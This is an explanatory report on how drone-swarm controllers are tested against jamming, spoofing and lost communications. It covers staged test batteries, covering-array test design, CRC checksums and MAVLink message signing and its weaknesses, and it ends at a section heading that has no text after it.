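# Testing drone-swarm controllers under jamming and lost communications: how the tests are designed and what they cannot rule out

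## What is a swarm controller, and how can its radio links fail?

A swarm controller is the software that determines what each vehicle in a group does, using that vehicle's own sensors and messages from the others. The vehicles may be drones, boats or ground robots. A person sets the task, such as searching a flooded district, and the software divides the work and keeps the vehicles apart with little further direction. Civil uses include delivery, surveillance and rescue. Armed forces have an extra reason to want swarms, because an enemy can cut the link between a remote pilot and an aircraft. Before a swarm is used, its developers put it through a diagnostic battery, the full set of checks and test runs it must pass.

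In this report, "swarm controller" means a distributed controller, with a copy running on every vehicle. Some designs instead keep all the decisions in one central computer, but that gives the group a single point of failure. Drone light shows also fall outside this definition. The largest involve more than 5,000 drones, all on pre-programmed routes with no conflicts to resolve in the air, according to *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023). Outdoor swarms whose members steer themselves are far smaller. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) presented ten drones flying with no central computer and claimed to be the first to do so. Nine years later, Balázs and colleagues flew 100.

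### Inside one vehicle

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes eight identical four-rotor drones whose layout is a convenient example. On each drone, a satellite navigation receiver updates the position eight times a second. A flight control unit runs the autopilot, the lower-level software that keeps the drone stable and flies it to the points the swarm controller sets. A separate computer the size of a credit card handles group-level tasks. One radio connects the drone to the other seven in a mesh network, in which vehicles relay each other's messages without a fixed base station. A second, long-range, low-capacity radio carries only messages to and from ground control. The hundred drones of Balázs and colleagues had much the same layout.

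The distinction between autopilot and swarm controller comes up throughout the testing of these systems. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013) describes a model based on the team's own quadcopters. In that model, the autopilot receives a desired velocity and brings the drone close to it over a second or so. The autopilot cannot check whether that velocity is sensible, so even one that works perfectly will fly a drone into its neighbour if the swarm controller sends it there.

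### One coordination cycle

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes distributed swarm control as a loop of four steps. Each drone first estimates its own position and velocity from its satellite receiver and motion sensors. It then broadcasts that estimate to the other drones. Next, its controller calculates how far away each neighbour is and how fast the gap is closing. Finally, the controller picks a velocity and sends it to the autopilot. Each controller works from its own data, and nothing checks the chosen velocities against one another before the drones move.

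In the 100-drone flight, each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second, and its controller sent the autopilot a new command twenty times a second. At that broadcast rate, each drone in a group of eight would receive 70 messages a second. A neighbour travelling at 6 metres per second moves up to 0.6 metres between broadcasts, so the software projected each neighbour forward in a straight line from its last report.

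Balázs and colleagues compute the velocity as a sum:

v = v(repulsion) + v(friction) + v(self-drive)

Repulsion starts when a neighbour comes inside a set radius and grows in proportion to how far inside the neighbour is. Friction reduces the difference in velocity between drones that are close together. Self-drive points towards the destination but turns aside where a neighbour's projected path is in the way. Other controllers use other terms, but Yao and colleagues describe three goals that most of them share: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and holding the formation. These goals often conflict, and designers balance them by tuning the weights under normal conditions. Repulsion, friction and self-drive all use what the neighbours have reported about themselves.

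### When messages go missing or arrive late

Packet loss is the share of sent messages that never reach the receiver, and it occurs even without jamming. In the outdoor flights of Phillips and colleagues, each drone received on average only about 60% of the messages it should have. After a loss, the controller has only the neighbour's previous report and typically acts as if the neighbour had kept its course. Losing one message in ten hardly matters, but losing several in a row while a neighbour is turning can. The team calculated that with 40% loss, at least one of five successive messages gets through 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). That figure holds only if the losses are independent, but a hill or a jammer tends to block several messages in a row.

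Delay is the time between sending a message and using it. The same drones took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average to pass a message in one set of flights, and in a later set the slowest took nearly 2.8 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, the top speed the team assumed, covers about 28 metres in that time. A controller that ignores timestamps treats the old position as the current one, while one that checks them may discard the message as expired and have nothing to replace it with. Corrections based on old positions also overshoot, and the group can begin to oscillate. Virágh and colleagues single out delay and communication range as the most dangerous influences on stability, and note that both are hard to measure and liable to change at random. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) points to fixed-wing swarms that lost coherence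 abruptly after small changes in their parameters, so good behaviour at one delay is weak evidence of good behaviour at a slightly longer one.

A network split divides the swarm into parts that cannot exchange messages with each other. *Multi-hop Differential Topology based Algorithms for Resilient Network of UAV Swarm* (2024) explains that losing many drones can cause a split. Ordinary work can too, because drones spread out to cover the ground during a search. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) therefore treats broken contact as something to design for rather than a rare exception. In many task-sharing methods, according to *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), each part then plans as if its partial information were complete, so two parts send drones to the same distant task while another task gets none. When the parts reconnect,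 the controllers compare bids without counting the distance already flown, and may reassign the same task back and forth until a deadline passes.

A single drone can also fall silent. The design in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) removes a drone from the roster once its regular "still here" signal has been absent for a set time. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), a destroyed drone's claim to its place in the formation fades within a bounded time, after which a surviving drone can fill the gap. Both rules have to work without information about why the signal stopped. With a short timeout, the swarm may treat drones as lost while they are still flying, possibly close by, but a longer timeout leaves gaps open for longer.

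### Jamming, spoofing and false messages

Jamming means transmitting radio energy that stops a receiver from picking up the signal it needs. When the target is the mesh network, the controller detects only that messages have stopped, and the cause is hard to establish on board. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists terrain, weather and interference among the swarm's own radios as other sources of trouble, and describes that interference as difficult to tell from an attack. The controller then applies whatever rule its designers wrote for a lost link, such as carrying on alone, hovering, returning home or landing. If all eight drones lose contact at once, they may all turn for home together and risk colliding, so the fail-operational design gives each drone its own return altitude in advance.

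Jamming satellite navigation deprives a vehicle of its position signal. The vehicle falls back on inertial sensors, which estimate position by adding up measured movements, so errors accumulate. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how, in tests for a US military research programme, the control software works from an increasingly inaccurate position for its own aircraft, and coordination with the others suffers. The receiver's loss of signal is detectable, however.

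Spoofing is the sending of a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, so the controller gets no warning. The receiver reports a wrong position as valid, and the controller corrects for an error that does not exist, steering the drone off course while its recorded position appears to stay on course. According to Yao and colleagues, many defences designed for single drones ignore small shifts in position because they look the same as ordinary satellite positioning error.

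False messages can come from a captured drone, a faulty one, or an outsider who records genuine messages and replays them later. Controllers that receive these messages treat the content as true, so they may steer around a drone that is not there or drop a task because a message lists it as done. Message authentication adds a code, made with a secret key, that shows a message came from a key holder and was not altered. This lets controllers reject messages invented by an outsider, but a captured drone may still hold the key, and a drone with a broken sensor will attach a valid code to a wrong position.

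### Why a swarm differs from a single drone

An error in one drone can cause another to crash. Yao and colleagues simulated five drones on a delivery flight past an obstacle, with drone 5 set to pass it on the right. They falsified the position of drone 4, which drifted away to the right and reported the false position to the others. The formation term in drone 5's controller pulled it towards drone 4 and outweighed the term for avoiding the obstacle. Drone 5 hit the obstacle, while drone 4 did not collide with anything. Drone 5's own receiver, autopilot and software all worked as designed, so an inspection of the wreck alone would probably find no fault.

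Phillips and colleagues loaded the same software package onto all eight drones, which made it easy to test on a desk and quick to deploy. It also means that any programming mistake is on all eight and can take effect in the same second. Extra drones therefore do not protect against a software fault the way a second engine protects an aircraft against an engine failure. A single wrong command can also affect every drone. To create a hazard for their collision-avoidance software, the team deliberately sent one instruction that directed all eight drones to the same point at the same height. Even with identical software, two of the drones showed a much wider spread of message delays than the rest, for reasons the team did not pursue.

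A swarm can survive losses that would end a single-drone mission. In simulated runs, the controller in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* repaired its formation after half the drones dropped out without warning. Having many drones protects a mission against the loss of some of them, but much less against a mistake they all share.

### Working, succeeding and being safe

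A test may measure whether the software runs, whether the mission succeeds, or whether anyone is harmed. People easily mistake a good result on one of these measures for a good result on all three.

A controller can miss its timing limits while the drones fly normally. In the early flights of Phillips and colleagues, a safety calculation with a time budget of 5 milliseconds took about 15. Its answers were still usable, and the overrun showed up only in the timing logs. Mission success needs its own measure. Liu and Zhang report that their method completes about 80% of rescue tasks in simulation when the radios reach 250 metres, but that figure does not measure how close the drones came to each other. Balázs and colleagues measured collision risk separately from throughput, the number of drones that reach their destinations in a given time, and found that the two trade off. In their simulations,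 spreading the drones out below a certain density brought the risk practically to zero, but fewer drones arrived per minute. Their 100-drone flight ended without a collision, but the logs recovered from 97 drones show a few approaches closer than 3 metres, the danger distance used in the simulations. The closest was about 1.5 metres. Whether that flight was safe depends on whether safety was defined beforehand as avoiding collisions or as staying 3 metres apart, and neither definition covers people on the ground.

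A safety response can also interrupt the mission by design. Phillips and colleagues' drones responded to a predicted collision by braking and hovering, which prevents the crash but suspends the mission until ground control sends an all-clear by radio.

### The ladder of test settings

Developers usually begin with software simulation, running the real control program on simulated vehicles. They then test the real computers and radios on a bench, feeding them simulated sensor readings. The next stage, a live, virtual and constructive test, mixes real vehicles in flight, simulated vehicles running the real software, and fully simulated actors. Engineers can impose the effects of jamming in software, without transmitting a jamming signal. Scheidt and colleagues argue for mixing real and simulated actors because a proper test of autonomy may need hundreds or thousands of independent actors, and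 using only real ones would cost too much and endanger people. The last stage is a full field trial, which uses only real vehicles in whatever weather and radio conditions occur.

Each test setting leaves out something that a later one can expose. Phillips and colleagues' simulator ran the same software package as the drones but passed messages without loss or realistic delay, so the 40% loss appeared only outdoors. In the team's survey of 330 research papers on swarms, only 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% flew more than three drones. Cost explains much of this, and it also limits what field trials can show, because more realistic tests can be repeated fewer times. Balázs and colleagues averaged 100 ten-minute simulations for each traffic density they tried, but their published flight statistics come from 400 seconds in the air.

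## What does a diagnostic battery test, and how are its conditions chosen?

Flight time is scarce, so a test team flies the swarm only after it has passed checks on the ground. The battery starts with parked drones, moves on to ordinary flight, and then adds faults, first singly, then together. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar build-up for autonomous systems in general, from small experiments on single components to assemblies, then whole vehicles, then teams of vehicles. It leaves the pass marks to each programme, so the marks in the table below are only illustrations, for eight drones searching a field.

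| Stage | The swarm passes if | The team records | The team stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and configuration identity | All eight drones hold the approved software and settings, apart from listed differences such as ID numbers | Version numbers, file checksums | Any file differs without a listed reason |
| Sensor and link health | Every sensor reports on schedule, and each drone receives at least 90% of every neighbour's messages | Sensor rates, packet loss and delay for each pair of drones | A sensor goes silent, or a link stays under 90% for a minute |
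| Navigation health | Each parked drone reports a position within 3 metres of a surveyed mark for ten minutes | Reported positions, satellites in view, the receiver's estimate of its own error | A reported position jumps by more than 3 metres |
| Flight with no fault | The drones finish the search and stay at least 3 metres apart | Independent tracks of every drone, commands, messages, calculation times | Two drones come within 8 metres and are still closing |
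| Flight with one injected fault | The drones begin the response their designers specified within 2 seconds and stay 3 metres apart | The same, with the time the fault began and the time each drone reacted | The same, or a drone leaves the test area |
| Flight with combined faults | The drones stay 3 metres apart and end in a safe state, even if they abandon the search | The same, with the order of the faults | The same |
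| Abort and return | Every drone obeys the abort command within 2 seconds, or follows its lost-link rule if it cannot hear the command, and lands in its own area | Time of the command, acknowledgements, paths, landing points | A drone does not respond, in which case a separate cut-off ends its flight |

### From parked drones to the abort command

The identity check comes first because every later result applies only to the software that produced it. The team can check for accidental changes in minutes by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the contents of files. If the team discovers after a week of flights that one drone carried an old settings file, it has tested a mix of configurations that nobody will deploy. Fixing a bug halfway through the battery causes the same problem, and the Department of Defense advises teams to rerun their failure tests after each change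 to the code.

The 90% reception threshold has to apply to each link separately. Eight drones have 56 one-way links between them, so if one drone receives nothing from one neighbour, average reception falls by less than 2 percentage points. To check navigation on the ground, the team can compare a drone's reported position with a surveyed point. In the air, the team needs cameras, radar or another tracker that does not depend on the drones' own receivers, because a spoofed drone logs itself as on course.

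Flights with no fault provide the baseline. If two drones sometimes pass 4 metres apart on a calm day with good links, a 4-metre pass during a jamming test is not evidence that jamming had an effect.

A safety pilot has to step in before the drones are close enough to fail the test. Suppose two drones are closing at 10 metres per second and the pilot's command takes half a second to act. The drones cover 5 metres in that time, so to keep them 3 metres apart, the pilot must step in at 8 metres. But a flight stopped at 8 metres cannot show whether the controller would have kept the drones 3 metres apart by itself. The team should decide beforehand how to count such flights, because discarding them removes the runs that came closest to failure and makes the results look better than they should. Replacing one of the two drones with a simulated one lets the approach continue without risking a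 collision.

For injected faults, a Department of Defense guidebook recommends failure-path testing. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error. To trigger one deliberately, testers might feed the system invalid inputs, slow or cut its network, exhaust its memory, or make two processes use the same data at once. The system passes if it responds in a controlled way, by recording the error, switching to a fallback, or giving up some functions while keeping others. The guidebook acknowledges that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult, and that testing may raise false alarms or miss failures that take time to appear, such as a memory leak that brings a drone down after forty minutes when the test flights last only ten.

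When a test combines faults, it should accept weaker mission performance but require the same separation between drones. The order of the faults can matter too. A drone that loses satellite navigation while its radio still works may be able to estimate its rough position from its neighbours' reports, if its designers provided for that. If the radio fails first, the drone has only old reports to use.

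Abort and return comes last in the table, but the team has to demonstrate a basic version before the first flight because every other flying stage relies on it for stopping. The team then repeats the test with faults active. Abort procedures can themselves be hazardous. The Department of Defense describes a case in which experts reviewed planned flight tests for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The plans had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. They found that the hand-over between human and software was ambiguous in some cases, and that the manoeuvre meant to make the hand-over safe might not be safe.

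### Which conditions are worth a flight

The stages don't specify which faults to inject, how severe to make them or what weather to fly in. The Department of Defense defines coverage as the range of conditions and combinations of conditions under which testers understand how a system behaves. It distinguishes this from code coverage, which is how much of a program's code ran during testing. A test in calm weather could run every line of a swarm's controller without showing how the swarm behaves in other conditions.

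The guidebook lists sun angle, wildlife, radio traffic and enemy action among the things that can vary, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Just 20 factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and 26 give about 2.5 trillion. According to the guidebook, a team that tests only in ideal conditions will overestimate the system. It also describes good coverage as harder to get when small changes in conditions have large effects, when nobody decided early how people would use the system, or when the simulations are unrealistic.

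Its main advice is to divide the work between fast, simplified simulations and a few flights, which are more accurate. The team uses simulation to set aside conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, and flies the ones in between. When a flight contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually a flaw in the model, which the team fixes before rerunning the batch. The method depends heavily on the simulator being right about which conditions are easy. A simulator that delivers every message, as Phillips and colleagues' did, would wrongly count heavy packet loss as easy. A few flights in supposedly easy conditions add little work and can catch such errors.

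Boundary testing finds the conditions in between. Suppose the smallest gap between drones is 9 metres when messages take 0.3 seconds, 8.5 metres at 0.6 seconds and 4 metres at 0.9. The result changes most between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, so the next runs should test delays in that range. Software can search for such steep changes across many factors at once, and can also flag single runs whose results lie far from the rest. The Department of Defense notes that this requires sufficiently representative models. If the boundary is wrong in the model, the team will fly its tests under the wrong conditions.

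### Ten factors at three levels

Suppose a team chooses ten factors: group size, packet loss, message delay, jammer position, loss of satellite navigation, wind, visibility, number of obstacles, battery charge and number of failed drones. It gives each factor three levels, such as 0, 20 and 40% for packet loss. The levels should extend to the operating limits, which bound the conditions in which the developer claims the system works. Those limits need to be realistic. Phillips and colleagues' drones lost an average of 40% of packets outdoors, so a top level of 20% would have left out conditions found in ordinary flying.

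Ten factors with three levels each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Flying them all, at ten minutes each, would take about 410 days of round-the-clock testing.

One way to reduce the number of runs is to change one factor at a time. For ten factors with three levels each, this takes one baseline run and two altered runs per factor, or 21 in total. Testers can then trace a failure directly to its cause, which is why the battery has a single-fault stage. But these runs never combine two faults. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, for a total of 405 combinations. The 21 runs cover 225 of these and miss all 180 in which both factors depart from the baseline.

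A covering array reduces the number of runs by testing many combinations of factor levels in each one. It is a table with one row per run and one column per factor, arranged so that every combination of levels for any two factors, or any other chosen number, appears in at least one row. Each run tests 45 pairs of levels, so covering all 405 pairs would take nine runs if no pair were repeated. Some repetition is unavoidable, and the proven minimum is 14 runs, as listed in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019).

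| What the set covers | Combinations to include | Runs | Flying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 405 | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Every three-way combination | 3,240 | 45 or fewer | 7.5 hours |
| Every four-way combination | 17,010 | 183 or fewer | 30.5 hours |
| Everything | 59,049 | 59,049 | about 9,840 hours |

The three-way and four-way sizes come from *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010). It presents a 45-run set that covers every three-way combination of twelve factors, down from 57 runs in the previous best known set, and a 183-run set that covers every four-way combination of eleven. Removing factors from a set leaves the rest fully covered, so ten factors need at most 45 runs for three-way coverage and 183 for four-way coverage, though smaller sets may exist.

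Charles Colbourn maintained online tables of the smallest known sets for many years. According to Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, the tables disappeared from his university's website in 2025 after he retired, though archived copies survive. The tables gave each set's size but only a hint of how to construct it, so a team still needs software to generate the runs. The team should then shuffle the order of the runs, because otherwise a wind that rises every afternoon might always coincide with the largest group.

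The case for testing combinations of only two or three factors rests on records of past software failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports on a web server in which a single value triggered about 40% of failures and two values together triggered another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. A pairwise test set would have been guaranteed to include the triggers of only about 70% of the failures, and the article calls such results inconclusive. They are even weaker evidence for a drone swarm, whose behaviour also depends on wind, momentum and the movement of neighbouring drones.

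### A failure that the pairwise set misses

Four of the ten factors are enough to show the gap. The nine runs below follow an array that Grömping prints in abstract form, and they include every pair of levels for any two of the four factors. The last column uses an invented rule. The drones fly 15 metres apart, each factor reduces that distance by 2 metres at its middle level and 4 metres at its worst, and two drones collide if the reductions add up to at least 15 metres.

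| Run | Packet loss | Delay | Wind | Satellite navigation | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | good | 0 m |
| 2 | medium | medium | medium | good | 6 m |
| 3 | high | high | high | good | 12 m |
| 4 | low | medium | high | patchy | 8 m |
| 5 | medium | high | low | patchy | 8 m |
| 6 | high | low | medium | patchy | 8 m |
| 7 | low | high | medium | lost | 10 m |
| 8 | medium | low | high | lost | 10 m |
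| 9 | high | medium | low | lost | 10 m |

The swarm passes all nine runs. Every pair of worst levels occurs in at least one run. For example, run 3 combines high loss with high delay, and run 8 combines lost navigation with high wind. With all four factors at their worst, the total is 16 metres and the drones collide, but no run contains that combination. Three factors at their worst and the fourth at its middle level use up only 14 metres, so the drones collide only when all four are at their worst.

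The 14-run set for ten factors has the same weakness. Any four factors have 81 combinations of levels, and 14 runs can cover at most 14, so at least 67 go untested. The 45-run set leaves at least 36 untested. Only the 183-run set is certain to include the fatal combination.

A team that measured the gaps in the nine runs can work out how many metres each factor removes, add up the largest reduction from each of the four factors, and predict the collision. It would get no warning if it had recorded only that all nine runs passed. The prediction works because the factors' effects in this example are additive. Software often behaves differently, and NIST (2016), the US standards institute, points out that a combination of inputs can change the path a program takes. Suppose the controller has a fallback mode that starts only when all four conditions hold, and a programmer has reversed a direction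 in it. The gaps measured in the other runs would not show the error.

### Dependent parts and an opponent who reacts

When a swarm is under attack, a team cannot set each factor independently or hold it constant during a flight, although the calculations so far assume it can. For example, a jammer in the middle of the group causes packet loss, so a radio test cannot include a run with a jammer there and 0% loss. Deleting that run could leave some pairings untested, because at least 180 of the 405 pairings in a 14-run set appear only once. The team instead needs an array designed to exclude impossible combinations, and the published sizes no longer apply. Imposing the packet loss in software makes the factors independent again, but makes the test less realistic if the software drops messages at random rather than in bursts.

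The parts of the controller also depend on one another. Delays of 0.3 and 0.6 seconds may both be harmless, while a delay of 0.45 seconds matches the rhythm at which the drones correct their spacing and makes the group oscillate. A test at three levels could miss that. Learned components make it harder to predict a controller's behaviour in untested conditions from its behaviour in tested ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components, and why testers struggle to generalise from particular results.

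One fatal combination among 59,049 might never occur by chance, but an opponent who discovers it can try to cause it on every flight. A jammer at one of three fixed positions also poorly represents an opponent who watches the swarm and moves. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces probe the system repeatedly and change their methods as testers learn more about it. It concedes that the assumptions behind the simulated enemy may not represent real threats, and that repeated attacks wear out equipment.

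These objections are serious if a covering array is treated as proof of safety, but they are a much weaker reason to go back to hand-picked demonstrations, which have all the same gaps and usually more. A developer choosing 14 flights will tend to choose conditions that went well in rehearsal, and nobody can say afterwards what was left out. With a covering array, the team fixes the conditions before it knows the results, and an outsider can count the missing combinations.

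A pessimistic engineer would have tried all four factors at their most severe levels and found the collision in one extra flight. This works only when the most severe levels are also the most dangerous, and in the oscillation example the middle delay was the dangerous one. A sensible battery therefore includes both the array and the combinations that worry its engineers.

The design can also account for an opponent to some extent if the team replaces the three jammer positions with three kinds of jammer: one that stays put, one that follows the group, and one steered by a simulated opponent. The pairwise set then tests each kind with every wind level and with every group size. The Department of Defense advises planning tests in sequence so that each round builds on the results of the last, and an automated search can start from the runs that came closest to failure. These methods do not cover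 tactics that nobody thought to list. The guidebook says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It advises programmes to keep testing after the system enters service, with people playing the attacker.

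## What do checksums, signatures and software checks prove?

A drone receives its neighbours' positions as strings of ones and zeros, and radio noise can flip any of them. Flipping one can turn a reported height of 40 metres into 104. A checksum lets the receiver catch most such changes, and test teams use the same kind of calculation to confirm that every drone holds the approved files.

Many protocols use a type of checksum called a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) found that CRCs generally catch more errors than checksums that add up the data, and often far more.

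### Dividing a short message

The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern of bits called a polynomial, and attaches the remainder to the message. The division involves no carrying or borrowing. To subtract one row of bits from another, the sender writes 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

For the message 1101 and the polynomial 1011, the remainder will have three bits, so the sender first adds three zeros to the message, making 1101000. It then lines up 1011 under the leftmost 1, subtracts, and repeats until only the last three places can contain a 1.

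| Step | Bits so far | Subtract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101000 | 1011000 | 0110000 |
| 2 | 0110000 | 0101100 | 0011100 |
| 3 | 0011100 | 0010110 | 0001010 |
| 4 | 0001010 | 0001011 | 0000001 |

The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011 and gets 000 if nothing has changed. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1111001, finds a remainder of 110 and discards the message.

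Some errors leave the remainder at zero. If noise flips three bits in the same pattern as the polynomial, 1101001 becomes 1100010, which also divides exactly, and the receiver accepts 1100 as the message. Of the 128 possible seven-bit strings, 16 divide exactly, so a completely scrambled string has a one in eight chance of passing.

### Which errors a 16-bit check catches

MAVLink is an open message format that many small drones use to communicate with ground stations and onboard computers. According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, every message carries a 16-bit checksum (a CRC), which has 65,536 possible values. If corruption is heavy enough to make the data and the checksum effectively random, they will match by chance about once in 65,536 cases. Koopman and colleagues note that this rate depends only on the length of the checksum, whatever formula produced it.

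When damage is lighter, the errors a checksum catches depend on its polynomial. MavNet's *Class Crc16*, the documentation of a third-party software library, gives MAVLink's polynomial in a shorthand that stands for x¹⁶ + x¹² + x⁵ + 1. In packets as short as MAVLink's, a checksum with this polynomial catches every error that flips two bits or any odd number of bits, and every burst of errors that fits within 16 consecutive bits. The tradeoff for catching all the odd-bit errors is that it misses about one in 32,768 of the errors that flip a larger even number of bits. Random corruption is equally likely to flip an odd or an even number of bits, so the overall miss rate is still one in 65,536.

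These guarantees can fail because of details outside the CRC. Koopman and colleagues describe how Firewire, a cable standard, has a 32-bit check that catches bursts of only 25 bits, because the calculation processes each byte's bits in the opposite order from how the cable sends them. They also warn about messages that state their own length. If noise changes the length, the receiver looks for the check in the wrong place and compares unrelated bits, so a single flipped bit can go undetected. MAVLink's packet has a length byte near the start and one CRC after the data, so it appears to have this weakness. FlexRay, a standard for car networks, protects the length with a separate CRC in a fixed position.

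MAVLink also uses its CRC to detect mismatched software. The sender includes in the calculation a number derived from the message type's definition, which lists what the message contains. If drone 3 has a new definition of the position message and drone 5 has the old one, drone 5 rejects drone 3's reports even when they arrive undamaged. The check cannot detect a mismatch between two programs that share a definition but use it differently, for example if one measures height from sea level and the other from the take-off point.

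### One undetected error in 130 hours

Suppose a drone in a group of eight hears each of the other seven twice a second. It receives 7 × 2 × 3,600 = 50,400 messages an hour. If 1% arrive corrupted, that is 504 an hour. One in 65,536 corrupted messages passes the check, so the drone accepts one about every 130 hours.

All eight drones are listening, so the group accepts a corrupted message about once every 16 hours. If the drones broadcast ten times a second, as in the 100-drone flight by Balázs and colleagues, that interval falls to a little over three hours. A 32-bit check would extend the interval for a single drone from 130 hours to about 970 years.

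The calculation assumes that corruption is random and that 1% of messages are still damaged when they reach the MAVLink check. Many radios run their own check and discard damaged packets first, which would lower that share. Weak noise also tends to flip only a few bits, which the CRC always catches. But a faulty relay might damage all messages in the same way, and if the CRC's generator polynomial divides that error pattern exactly, the check misses every damaged message.

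A worked example by Koopman and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. An imaginary control panel sends a 64-byte message to an aircraft's autopilot 20 times a second, over a cable that gets one bit in 100 million wrong. An undetected error could cause a mid-air collision, so the designers allow no more than one per billion flight hours. If damaged messages pass the check at random, a 16-bit check lets through about 5.6 errors per million hours, thousands of times too many, so the designers need a 32-bit check. If the bit errors are independent, a well-chosen 10-bit CRC is enough, because it catches every one-bit and two-bit error, and three errors in the same message are extremely rare.

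The effect of an undetected error depends on the message. The imaginary panel sends changes in altitude, such as "100 feet higher", so a single error leaves the autopilot holding the wrong altitude until someone corrects it. In a swarm, the next broadcast replaces a wrong position half a second later, but a message that wrongly lists a task as done may have a lasting effect. Designers can reduce the risk by repeatedly sending complete values instead of changes, or by giving messages with lasting effects a longer checksum.

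Koopman and colleagues advise measuring the error rate on the actual equipment in its worst expected environment, because the rate in a communications standard is a requirement that the equipment may not meet. They also recommend tracking how many messages the receiver rejects. If a drone that should reject about 500 an hour starts rejecting 5,000, undetected errors have probably become ten times as frequent too. The checking software can also fail, and if it fails by accepting everything, the log will show a perfect link. A team can find this fault on the bench by sending deliberately damaged messages and checking whether the drone rejects them.

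### What a secret key adds

A checksum does not protect against forged messages, because calculating it requires no secret. Anyone who wants a receiver to accept the message 1010 can do the same division, attach the remainder 011 and send 1010011. Message authentication prevents this by making the attached code depend on a key that outsiders do not have.

Message signing is optional in MAVLink. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes 13 extra bytes on each signed message: one for the radio link, six for the time, and six for the signature. To make the signature, the sender joins a 32-byte secret key to the message and the time, then puts the result through SHA-256, a hash function that converts data of any length to a fixed-length number. The first 48 bits of that number are the signature. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message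 if the signatures differ.

A random guess at a 48-bit signature has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of succeeding, so a forger sending a thousand guesses a second would need roughly 9,000 years on average. Signing also removes the 130-hour problem, because a randomly corrupted message would have to pass both the CRC and the signature check. In practice, the key is an easier target than the signature. MAVLink lets an operator create the key from a typed phrase, and an attacker who has recorded signed messages can test likely phrases against them without transmitting anything. Partly for this reason, MAVLink advises developers to remove signatures from flight logs before saving them.

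NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, covers drones that leave message signing turned off. Anyone who can reach such a drone's MAVLink connection can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on its computer. A US government cybersecurity team rated the severity at 9.3, in the critical range.

A drone can support message signing without using it. Signing is off by default in PX4, an open-source autopilot. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, turning on the setting has no effect until someone also loads a key, and without one the drone accepts every message. A team that checked only the settings file could therefore find signing set to "always" on a drone that accepts commands from anyone. To test whether the drone enforces signing, the team has to send an unsigned command and see whether the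 drone obeys it.

Even with a signing key loaded and the strictest setting selected, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. These can come from equipment that does not support signing, and rejecting a genuine collision warning could be fatal. The exception also lets an outsider report aircraft that do not exist. MAVLink leaves the rule on unsigned messages to each developer, so two drones that support MAVLink signing can respond differently to the same forged message.

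### Stolen keys, old messages and honest mistakes

MAVLink uses the same key to make and check signatures. If all eight drones share one key, anyone who extracts it from a captured drone can sign messages as any of the other seven. A separate key for each pair of drones would limit the damage, but eight drones would need 28 keys, and each drone would have to sign every broadcast seven times. An attacker could also intercept the key while it is being loaded. In ArduPilot, another open-source drone project, the setup command sends the key to the vehicle unencrypted, so the operator needs a secure link (ArduPilot, *Packet Signing*). PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable.

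Someone without the key can record a genuine signed message and resend it. MAVLink limits this by requiring each message's timestamp to increase. A receiver discards a message that is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. Within that minute, a receiver can accept an old message if it has received nothing newer from that sender. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 600 metres in a minute, so the swarm controller needs its own, much shorter age limit.

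Restarting a drone can weaken this protection. PX4 saves the current time when it shuts down properly, but most operators unplug the battery instead, so the saved time usually dates from when someone loaded the key. Under MAVLink's rules, a drone without a battery-powered clock should correct its time once it receives satellite signals. If a jammer blocks those signals, the drone may accept messages recorded days earlier, until a newer signed message arrives and moves its clock forward. A drone with this weakness could pass both a replay test with good satellite reception and a jamming test with no replayed messages, which is another reason for the diagnostic battery to combine faults.

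Authentication also does nothing about an honest sender with a false position. Detecting that error requires some other evidence of where the drone is.

### Checking the software itself

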